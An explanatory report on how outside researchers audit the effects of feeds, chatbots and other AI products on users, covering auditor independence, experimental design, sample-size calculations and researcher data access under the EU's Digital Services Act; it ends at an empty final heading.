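# Auditing AI's effects on users from outside, across platforms and products

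## What it means to audit AI's effects on users from outside

An external audit of an AI system is a systematic test by people who do not work for the company that runs it. Academics, journalists, non-profit groups and regulators run these audits to find out how ranked feeds, chatbots and similar products affect their users. They start at a disadvantage because the company holds the code and usage logs and can change the product at any time, and because most people use several of these products, often on the same day.

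Suppose someone has been sleeping badly. At breakfast a social media app shows her three videos praising magnesium tablets, picked by a ranking algorithm. On the train she asks a chatbot whether magnesium helps. At work she types the same question into a search engine and reads the AI-written summary above the links. She mentions it in an email to a friend, and the mail program finishes her sentence with "worth a try". In the pharmacy she asks her smart glasses to compare two labels, then buys a bottle.

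The social media company knows how long she watched. The chatbot's maker has the conversation, the search company has the query, the mail provider has the suggestion she accepted, and the maker of the glasses has a spoken question and perhaps a picture of a shelf. One firm may own two of the five products and have the records from both, but no firm has all five, and none knows whether she would have bought the tablets anyway. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, part of a think-tank report on AI and human autonomy, argues that only the platforms have the detailed records of individuals over time that would settle such questions, and that existing rules assess one system at a time. Those records would help a great deal, but even a complete set from one company would cover only its part of the woman's day.

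### Who counts as an outsider

A company's own staff can read the code and run experiments on live users, which outsiders cannot do without permission. But staff answer to the company whose product they criticise. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that Google dismissed researchers who had written critically about large language models, and that Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

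A company can also hire an outside auditor. The contract then sets the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and the company often decides what the public gets to read. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts of an audit that the consultancy ORCAA did for HireVue, a maker of hiring software. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, rank auditors by who controls them. Self-review ranks lowest, followed by a second team under the same management, a separate organisation that the audited company pays, and finally an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays, with an enforceable right of access. They note that the audited company pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. It also pays for the yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires of the largest platforms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes ways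 to limit the conflict of interest, such as compulsory disclosure of financial ties and standard terms that keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

In the strict sense, an external auditor is neither employed by nor under contract to the company being audited, but the literature uses its terms inconsistently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external auditor" for a firm that the company hires. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls the same firm a second-party auditor. Raji and colleagues count a human rights assessment commissioned by Facebook itself as a third-party audit. A reader therefore learns more from asking who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could have stopped publication than from the label.

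Some cases are hard to classify under any definition, such as experiments that academics run jointly with a platform. These experiments provide the best evidence of cause, according to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), but they are rare and require the platform's agreement.

### Exposure and effect

Exposure is what a system shows, says or suggests to a person. An effect is the difference that exposure makes to what the person does, believes or feels, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a woman is shown three videos about magnesium and then buys magnesium tablets. The videos are exposure, but if she had been planning to buy the tablets since last week and would have bought them anyway, the videos had no effect on the purchase.

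Most algorithm audits measure only exposure, although common definitions of an audit are broader. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) repeats a standard definition, in which an audit assesses a system's negative impacts on people's rights and interests. It then describes the usual practice, in which auditors send in bots or human testers and infer the system's behaviour from its responses. Bandy's (2021) review of the field, *Problematic Machine Behavior*, excluded nine papers on how people experience or perceive algorithms because they studied human behaviour, not machine behaviour.

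Auditors have two decent reasons for leaving users out. First, a fake account behaves identically every time, so an auditor can change one detail and attribute any difference in output to that change. In 2015 researchers used a tool called AdFisher in this way and found that Google showed more ads for high-paying jobs to accounts that gave their gender as male. That is a problem whether or not any particular woman would have applied, so the auditors only needed to measure exposure. Second, measuring an effect requires changing what people see, and outsiders usually cannot change the platform.

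What a feed shows users can be a poor guide to how it affects them. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 243 users of X spend one week on the ranked feed and one on the chronological feed, in random order. The ranked feed contained less news, from less extreme sources, and people's behaviour on the site changed, but their opinions of the platform and its news hardly changed. An auditor who had only counted news links would have had to guess at the effects on behaviour and opinions.

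### From housing tests to algorithm audits

This kind of audit comes more from research on racial discrimination than from accounting. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers surveyed race relations together, often with residents doing the interviews. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large tests in which people posed as prospective tenants and buyers. These tests documented discrimination against Black applicants across the country.

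Human testers differ in more ways than race, however carefully researchers match them. So researchers moved to paper. In a correspondence test they send employers fictitious résumés of equal quality and let chance decide which name goes on which. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements like this, with four résumés each, and found that white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. (Vecchione and colleagues turn the figure round and put Black applicants at 50% less likely to get a call, which would be a considerably bigger gap. Fifty percent more for one group is a third fewer for the other.)

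These tests achieved their rigour by looking at only one moment in the process, which Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice". They cite an analysis of over 100 hiring audits that found substantial further discrimination after the callback, though only 13 of the audits followed applicants as far as a job offer. An algorithm audit that stops at the system's output likewise misses what happens afterwards.

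Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, brought the method to internet platforms. Their opening case was older than the web: American Airlines had built a reservation system for travel agents and arranged the display so that its own flights came up first, until regulators in 1984 required such systems to reveal their sorting criteria to anyone who asked. They also saw how the job would change. The housing tests estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general. An algorithm audit names one company, and the company may fight back. They set out five designs:

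- **Code audit:** researchers obtain the source code and read it.
- **Noninvasive user audit:** researchers ask users what they see, or collect records of their normal use, and change nothing.
- **Scraping audit:** a script sends the platform many queries and saves the answers.
- **Sock puppet audit:** programs pose as users through fake profiles, or scripted accounts.
- **Crowdsourced audit:** researchers recruit real people as testers.

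Sandvig and colleagues thought the last of these the most promising. They had little hope for code audits, since an algorithm's behaviour depends on the data it runs on and few people can predict it by reading the code. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) points out that without real users as a benchmark, nobody can tell whether results from scripted accounts hold outside the artificial set-up.

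By 2021 Bandy had found 62 audits of public systems, of which 25 examined search and only 8 examined recommendation. His list of methods, like the earlier one, has five entries, but it drops the noninvasive user audit and adds the "carrier puppet", a fake account whose actions affect real users. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, extended the review to 176 studies and found them concentrated on a few platforms, the United States and English. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, point out that only one of the 176 inspected source code, and that it looked at news apps. They add that the other designs can establish that a system behaves in some way but not why.

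All five designs put a researcher in charge, but users sometimes find problems before researchers do. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how Twitter users noticed that the site's image cropping favoured white faces over Black ones, then tested it together in public. Twitter had checked the tool for bias before release and missed this problem.

### Adding the user's response

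In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) proposed auditing both what a system delivers and how its users respond. Auditors vary the system's inputs to see how its outputs change, and vary what users see to observe how they react. Since outsiders cannot alter the platform itself, Lam and colleagues altered its pages before they reached users. They did this with a browser extension, a small program that can record or change what a site shows.

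Researchers tested the method on targeted advertising, using an extension that recorded the ads each participant saw for one week. The extension then paired participants at random and, for a second week, replaced each person's ads with ads meant for their partner. The 244 people who finished rated their interest in their own ads at 3.89 on a seven-point scale, and in their partner's ads at 2.74.

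Researchers can compare effects on outcomes as different as clicks, minutes and moods by expressing them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome usually varies among people. First-week interest had an SD of 1.87, so the drop of 1.15 points is about 0.6 SD. Lam and colleagues report 0.56, apparently because they divided by the SD of the individual changes. The drop is substantial by either calculation.

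It is harder to say whether the swap caused all of it. Each participant was compared with herself, which removes differences between people but not differences between weeks. For example, the second survey may have bored participants. The standard remedy is a control group, people who go through the same two weeks and take the same surveys but keep their own ads. This works best with random assignment, such as a coin toss to decide who joins which group. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, and with enough people those differences mostly even out, so a later gap larger than chance would produce points to the treatment. This study randomly chose who swapped ads with whom, but it had no control group because everyone swapped.

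The same caution applies to the finding that drew the most attention. After a week of exposure, interest in the partner's ads had risen by 16.9%, while interest in people's own ads had fallen by 1.6%. Lam and colleagues suggest that familiarity accounts for much of targeting's apparent effect. This is an interesting lead, but it rests on follow-up comparisons, and in their overall model the change of week had a significant effect only on whether people recognised ads.

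Participants also don't always do what a study asks. Of the 402 who joined, 158 did not finish. Those who stayed could switch the extension off, though they said they rarely did, and they still saw their usual ads on their phones. Excluding those who quit could bias the results, because they may differ from those who stayed, for example by being more irritated by bad ads. The intention-to-treat effect avoids this problem by comparing the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. Suppose an extension hides AI summaries from 500 people, 100 of whom switch it off, while another 500 browse as usual. If hiding the summaries leads those who comply to open ten more links a week and does nothing for the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is eight links a week per person. That understates the effect on people who go without the summaries, but it preserves the protection against bias that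 random assignment provides. Calculating it also requires outcomes for people who quit, and an extension stops recording once someone removes it.

### Four families of products

How much an outside auditor can do depends on the product. If the same input produces the same output, another team can check the result. If users can switch the AI off, the auditor can compare outcomes with and without it. If a record remains of what users saw, the auditor does not have to rely on their memory.

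| Product family | Are outputs repeatable? | Can a user switch the AI off? | Is a record left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and video feeds | Hardly ever | Partly, through settings or a chronological view | Mostly with the company |
| Generative tools such as chatbots | Not word for word, but auditors can repeat a prompt many times | Only by not using the product | Usually a full transcript in the user's account |
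| Office software with AI features | Fairly, given the same draft and the same version | Often, though an employer may decide | The finished text, with nothing to mark the AI's share |
| Immersive devices (headsets, smart glasses) | Only in staged scenes | Usually, but bystanders cannot | Little, and often without the visual context |

Feeds change with the user's history, the time of day and the supply of posts. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes such content as dynamic and short-lived. X now uses its language model Grok in ranking, which according to Bekavac and Mayer makes the system partly non-deterministic, so the same inputs can produce different feeds. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the app reproduce poorly and that their findings soon go out of date. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer EU users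 a feed that does not rely on profiling, but that feed may still use AI. Controls also do not always work as labelled. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) cites TikTok users who pressed "Not Interested" and kept getting similar content, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) notes that a setting matters only if people understand it and can perceive the change.

A chatbot's wording is partly random, so one answer is weak evidence of how it usually responds. An auditor can send the same prompt 500 times and describe how the answers vary, but nobody can do this with the feed a particular person saw last Tuesday. Choosing a comparison is harder, because turning off the AI leaves no product. The auditor has to decide whether the person would otherwise have asked a friend, searched the web, or let the question drop.

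Office software is nearly the reverse. Researchers can easily run an experiment by turning off autocomplete, because the mail program still works well without it. But once the woman has sent her email, "worth a try" looks like her own phrase, and a suggestion that she read and rejected leaves no trace in the text, though it may have changed what she wrote next. AI summaries in search are similarly hard to study because they appear in a tool that people opened for another purpose and may shape a choice without a click.

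With headsets and glasses, the input includes whatever the wearer is looking at. An auditor can put two bottles on a table and ask the same question fifty times, but real use is harder to audit. Even if the app kept a transcript of a wearer's visit to a pharmacy, the auditor couldn't interpret "the one on the left is cheaper" without seeing the shelf.

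## Defining the effect to be measured and the sample it needs

"AI is changing what people think" is too vague to test because it does not specify which people, which product or which opinions. Someone who believes it can dismiss any null result by pointing to a group that nobody surveyed. Vague terms also cause problems in legal audits. The DSA requires platforms to use "plain and intelligible language" but does not define the phrase, so, according to *Beyond the Checkbox*, platforms and auditors came up with their own benchmarks, with inconsistent results.

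To make the worry testable, an auditor has to fix five things. For the autocomplete that offered "worth a try" to the woman buying magnesium, they might be:

- **Population:** American adults who write emails or posts at least once a week.
- **Exposure:** a writing assistant whose suggestions favour standardised testing in schools.
- **Comparison:** the same writing task with no suggestions.
- **Outcome:** agreement, on a seven-point scale, that schools should use such tests.
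- **Period:** straight after writing, and again four weeks later.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* addresses a closely related question. In two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote about social issues with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and the attitudes they then reported shifted towards that side. According to Science News, the topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. The experiments don't show how far ordinary autocomplete, which nobody has deliberately slanted, moves opinion.

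Drug researchers use a similar checklist. *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024) lists its parts as population, treatments, endpoint, summary measure and "intercurrent events", which are events during a trial that complicate the result, such as a patient stopping the tablets. In an audit, a participant may uninstall the extension, or the company may replace its model partway through. The auditor should decide beforehand how to treat both. *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026) suggests checking a draft question by asking whether the researcher would know what to calculate if she had data on the whole population.

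### Compared with what?

The choice of comparison needs the most thought, because it can change the same product's measured effect severalfold. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and measured their opinions on a 100-point scale. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points compared with no persuasive conversation. That effect was 3.50 points larger than the August 2024 version's, and 2.71 points larger than the 9.05 points for xAI's rival model, Grok-3.

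A regulator who wants to know whether persuasive chatbots change voters' opinions needs the 11.76 figure. Someone checking whether an update made the product more persuasive needs the 3.50 figure, and a buyer choosing between the two companies needs the 2.71 figure. An auditor who compared the product only with its rival might report a small effect and miss that both products shift opinion by around ten points.

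Comparing versions of a product with each other also doesn't measure the effect of having the product at all. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots, and to different kinds of conversation, for four weeks. It detected no significant effect of the assignment on loneliness. But everyone had a chatbot, so comparing the groups could not show the effect of having one.

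Comparing users with non-users does not solve the problem either. Hedrih (2026) reports on a year-long study that found loneliness may lead people to use chatbots. Users would then be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, so the auditor needs to assign people at random.

Comparisons between using AI and not using it are getting hard to arrange. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, randomly selected which of their own tasks software developers could do with AI. In early 2025, AI made experienced developers 19% slower. When METR repeated the experiment later that year, some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks for the same reason. Returning developers were now an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both estimates had wide margins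 of error that included no effect. METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones AI helps most.

People in a "no AI" group may also use AI without meaning to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, warns that a control group with ordinary web access now encounters AI in search engines. The control condition is often better described as "life as usual", which for many people already includes a chatbot.

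### Choosing an outcome

Behaviour logs let researchers measure what people do without relying on their memory. A browser extension can record minutes spent, clicks and likes (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024, *Reranking Social Media Feeds*). But a log does not show what the behaviour meant. More time on an app may reflect enjoyment or a habit the person would like to break. If people open fewer links under an AI summary, the summary may have answered their question or misled them. A desktop extension also misses what people do on their phones.

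Surveys measure opinions more directly, although participants may guess the study's purpose and answer accordingly. Related questions can also give different results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search pages. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but placement made no such difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported. A researcher who had asked only about attitudes would have given placement more weight than the other answers justify.

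The main risk in measuring wellbeing is confusing a pleasant experience with a beneficial one. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days. These participants became lonelier and less satisfied with life than people who carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that they still rated the conversations as pleasant, so a star rating at the end of each chat would have wrongly suggested a benefit. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a milder mismatch among 296 students. Those who chatted with a supportive bot reported less negative mood than those who kept a one-sentence journal, but no less loneliness.

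Skill is different from performance. Someone who writes better code with an assistant may have learned a lot or nothing, and only a later test without the assistant can show which. People's own estimates of an effect can't replace measuring it. Fortune reported that the developers in METR's first experiment expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. Completion times can also mislead, since some of METR's later participants said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the popular word "uplift" for such effects, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

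The timing of measurement matters for every kind of outcome. In Hackenburg's first study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion from the French trial. Its participants felt less lonely after a single 15-minute chat, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Both results could be right, because people could feel less lonely after 15 minutes and lonelier after a month. The studies also differed in their participants and comparisons, so timing may not fully explain the conflict.

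### Writing the plan down first

Suppose a researcher measures twenty outcomes, none of which the product affects. If she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, and the outcomes are independent, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect" (1 − 0.95²⁰). If she also tries splitting the sample by age, excluding inattentive participants or changing the time window, the risk rises further. This can happen even if she is honest, because every choice can look sensible after she has seen the data.

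The standard protection is preregistration. Before collecting data, researchers deposit a dated plan stating which outcomes count and how they will analyse them. Fréget, Reshef and Senik did this for the French trial in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). They specified all five parts of the question, chose the intention-to-treat effect as the main result, and said how they would handle people who dropped out. They also recorded two opposite predictions, that daily conversations might help people to reflect or might encourage them to brood, so that they could not later present either result as the one they had expected.

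Their plan groups the outcomes into three families (wellbeing, relationships and time spent with others) and makes the significance test stricter within each family to allow for the number of outcomes. Researchers can also combine many questions into one index and test it once, though an index can hide which answers changed. When researchers test outcomes separately, readers should check how many they tested. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) preregistered ten primary outcomes and found significant effects on three. Chance alone would produce, on average, one false positive in every two such studies, so it could account for one of the effects but is unlikely to explain all three.

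Preregistration does not improve a bad question, because a team can commit in advance to the wrong comparison and then carry out the plan perfectly.

### How many people?

The required sample follows from the smallest effect the auditor wants to be able to detect. Call that effect *d*, measured in SDs, and suppose there are two groups of *n* people each. Even if the product does nothing, the groups' averages will differ somewhat by luck. The typical size of that chance difference, its standard error, is √(2/*n*). By convention, researchers call a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. So *d* has to equal (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*), which rearranges to:

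*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² per group

The formula allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real effect. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of 0.12 SD on political opinions, which takes about 1,089 people per group to detect. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 SD on political hostility, which takes about 21,500 per group.

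Auditors can reduce the required sample by measuring the outcome before the experiment as well as after it. Much of the variation among people exists before the experiment starts, and a baseline measure lets the analyst remove it. If the baseline correlates at ρ with the final outcome, the required sample shrinks to (1 − ρ²) of its original size, so a correlation of 0.8 cuts it to 36%.

| Effect to detect | Per group, no baseline | Baseline correlated at 0.5 | Baseline correlated at 0.8 |
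|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | 1,089 | 817 | 392 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,356 | 3,267 | 1,568 |
| 0.027 SD | 21,509 | 16,132 | 7,744 |

A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for many outcomes. In *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials*, Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019) calculated 464 such correlations from 20 health trials and found an average of 0.50, which reduces the required sample by only a quarter. Party loyalty is probably more stable than back pain, but an opinion that barely changes from month to month may also be one that feeds and chatbots can't change.

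Real studies need more people than the table shows. Fréget and colleagues planned to recruit 10,000 people because they expected to lose 2,000. If a fifth of the treated group switches the extension off, as in the example of the hidden AI summaries, the sample must grow by 56% to make up for the smaller intention-to-treat effect. Dividing the 5% false-positive risk among ten outcomes adds about 70% to the sample. Online advertising cost the team behind the 0.027 result $50 to $90 for each person who installed its extension, according to Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*. At those prices, two groups of 21,500 would cost between $2.2 million and $3.9 million.

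### Why small studies overstate effects

When a study is too small, a statistically significant result tends to overstate the effect, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose the true effect is 0.12 SD and an auditor can afford only 200 people per group. The standard error is 0.1, so an estimate must be at least 0.196 to count as significant, and she has about a 22% chance of getting one. Such an estimate will be more than 50% too large, and on average it will be about double the true effect.

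*The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median trial it covers had a 13% chance of detecting the true effect. With a 13% chance, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020) found the same pattern in research on people using technology, where studies with less statistical power reported larger effects.

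The error can carry over into the next study. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes researchers who plan a follow-up around an inflated first result, recruit too few people, find nothing and conclude that the effect has failed to replicate. Even the respectable estimate of 0.12 from X has a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21, and a team would need 9,800 people per group to detect an effect of 0.04 without a baseline measure. It is safer to plan around the smallest effect that would matter to a regulator or a user than around the first published estimate.

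### What an average can hide

An average effect of 0.027 SD could mean that everyone shifted by that trivial amount, or that 2.7% of people shifted by a full SD and nobody else changed. Exposure is often concentrated in a few people. Piccardi and colleagues cite a finding that 1% of Twitter users consumed 80% of the fake news on the site during the 2016 American election. If a product lowers the wellbeing of one user in a hundred by a full SD, the average falls by only 0.01 SD, and detecting that drop would take 156,800 people per group.

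Changing the question can reduce the sample needed. If auditors could identify the vulnerable 1% beforehand and study only them, the same formula would give 16 people per group. But auditors can seldom identify these people, and exposing them to the product may be unethical. Auditors can also count serious events instead of averaging scores on a scale. If 1% of people would have a crisis without the product and 2% have one when they use it, a similar calculation gives about 2,300 people per group.

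## Getting access to data: laws, company terms and closed products

The largest platforms hold records on far more people than any of these samples require. On a service with 45 million users, two groups of 21,500 would be about a thousandth of the total. Until recently, outsiders could get some platform data for free. In 2023 Twitter, now X, withdrew its free API (an interface through which a program requests data from a service) for academics. X went on selling data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing mismatch between the demand for independent evidence about platforms and the means of producing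 it.

Both tools showed what people posted and how others reacted, but not what a ranked feed had shown a particular person. When outsiders lost these tools, they lost a good view of how content spreads, though they had never had a good view of what each person saw.

The EU has since turned some of this access into a legal right. Article 40 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There are now 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Paragraph 12 of the article covers public data and paragraph 4 covers internal data. Both allow access only for research on "systemic risks". This term is broad and includes risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors, public health and mental wellbeing, as well as illegal content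 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A study of videos that promote magnesium tablets could probably qualify under public health.

### Public data and the case against X

Researchers who want public data apply directly to the company. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what their research needs. They do not need a university post, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that people at non-profit groups can apply too. But the company decides whether applicants meet the conditions, so it can turn away people who want to study it.

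In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA, and €40 million of that was for obstructing researchers. According to Bekavac and Palmieri, X read the eligibility rules too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, tightly limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and used its contract terms to forbid them from collecting data themselves. The decision established that a platform may not use prices to restrict research, and may not reject applicants for their affiliation or location, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

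In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to put this right. Under the plan, described in the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen applications faster, give eligible researchers public data for free and drop the contract terms that prohibit them from scraping its pages. X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. The Board for Digital Services, which includes the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

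Even approved researchers may find much of the data missing. Bekavac and Palmieri describe a test of Instagram's and TikTok's official research tools during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. Researchers used scripted accounts to record every post the apps recommended, then requested the same posts through the official tools. Meta's tool leaves out accounts below a certain number of followers, and this rule alone excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts had become inaccessible, often because they broke the platform's rules. Political posts became inaccessible at roughly twice that rate.

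The posts that remained came with less information. TikTok sends 186 data fields to a user's browser with its posts but only 32 to researchers. Many of the missing fields record what the platform did, such as attaching a moderation label, pushing a post down the ranking or marking it as AI-made. An auditor who relied on the official tool would learn more about TikTok's users than about its algorithm. X's tool may turn out to be better, but in its plan X promises only "appropriate volumes of data" and does not define the phrase.

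The European Commission also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over public data in October 2025. It has since settled another part of the Meta case. The commitments in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026) cover reporting illegal content and handling complaints, but not researcher access.

### Internal data for vetted researchers

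Public data cannot show how long someone watched a video or which version of an algorithm chose it. For that, a researcher needs paragraph 4 of Article 40, which has worked in practice only since late October 2025, when detailed rules took effect. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to the Digital Services Coordinator in her own country (the national DSA regulator) or to the one where the platform has its EU base.
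2. A coordinator in her own country writes an initial assessment and forwards the application. The platform's coordinator takes the decision.
3. The coordinators have 80 working days to check the application and, if it passes, to draft a formal request to the company.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. It may do so on two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that disclosure would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative.
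5. The coordinator rules on the objection, and a mediator can help if the two sides disagree. The company then provides the data within the period that the request sets.

The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, usually makes the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* notes that it oversees Meta, X, TikTok and Google. The regulator's page *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. In addition to meeting those for public data, the researcher must belong to a research organisation, show that her study will help to explain systemic risks in the EU or assess measures against them, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. The regulator can end her access if she no longer meets the conditions, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

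*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how a serious application for TikTok data failed. The team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not deliver properly, and for internal records such as reported content and the guidelines that moderators follow. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions.

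The team had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods it wanted, or shown that it could keep the data secure. Its members worked full time at universities, but it failed to prove this because it had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept. Goanta and Iamnitchi had assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply, but the procedure fell under Irish law and the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion. They now advise treating an application as a legal filing by a university, with its lawyers and security staff involved from the start, though a small non-profit group may not have such staff.

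### How many requests have succeeded

Researchers had expected to use the new right heavily. Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 of them in 2025, and 103 planned to submit a total of 602 applications within the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next*. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months in. Stating a plan in a survey takes little effort, and the work of applying probably explains much of the gap.

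No researcher had obtained data by then, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. Four months later, on 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave a talk on which Bruns (2026) took notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. According to those notes, coordinators had still not approved any application for internal data, and they were asking researchers several rounds of questions before even considering approval. These figures include no official total for refusals. The Commission described the 49 applications as under assessment, although Ireland had refused the TikTok request in February.

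The procedure also suits research on a single product much better than research on several. Each platform requires a separate application, so a team following the same people across three services would have to get three approvals and then find a lawful way to link the records.

### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Germany, was among the first to apply, filing its request with the German coordinator in the first week of the new rules. It fears that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, are taking readers away from news sites. As the group explains in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, it asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. It had filed an earlier request, about chatbots and the European elections, on 17 February 2024, when the rules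 were originally due to take effect, but they took effect 20 months late, long after the vote.

Because Google has its EU base in Ireland, the German coordinator can only give an opinion on the request. AlgorithmWatch had still not received the data in mid-September 2026, more than ten months after filing, going by Weller's statement that no application had succeeded. In early September, twelve days before that statement, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its access as a vetted researcher, but the page they link to only announces the request.

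Even complete traffic figures would not isolate the effect of the summaries, because searches that trigger a summary may differ from those that do not. AlgorithmWatch would also need results from a test in which Google hid the summaries from a random group of users. Companies routinely run such experiments, known as A/B tests. Bruns notes that researchers asked for access to them while the EU was drafting the rules.

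### What counts as "data"

Whether researchers can get A/B tests depends on what counts as "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor its detailed rules define the term. A floating signifier is a term without a settled meaning, which rival groups can define to suit themselves. Annabell argues that companies interpret "data" narrowly, as ready-made, anonymised statistics. This interpretation would make it harder for researchers to read internal documents or study how moderators reach decisions.

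Annabell draws on ten submissions that companies made while the rules were in draft, covering 15 of the 25 very large services of the time, and on the catalogues of available data that companies began to publish in November 2025. In the submissions, Booking.com and Amazon argued that data should mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta said it should not have to create new data for researchers. The catalogues vary just as much. Meta and Google mostly link to existing tools, whereas the fashion retailer Zalando lists A/B tests and documents on moderation.

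This argument is still unsettled. An introductory passage in the detailed rules lists A/B test results, records of changes to moderation and internal documentation as examples of what researchers may request. The passage guides how regulators read the law but does not bind them as an article would, and it is untested because no requests have been approved. Meta's point may be the most troublesome for research on effects. Companies' experiments usually measure clicks and minutes, and if a company has never asked users whether they feel lonely, researchers have no record of loneliness to request.

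### ChatGPT as a search engine

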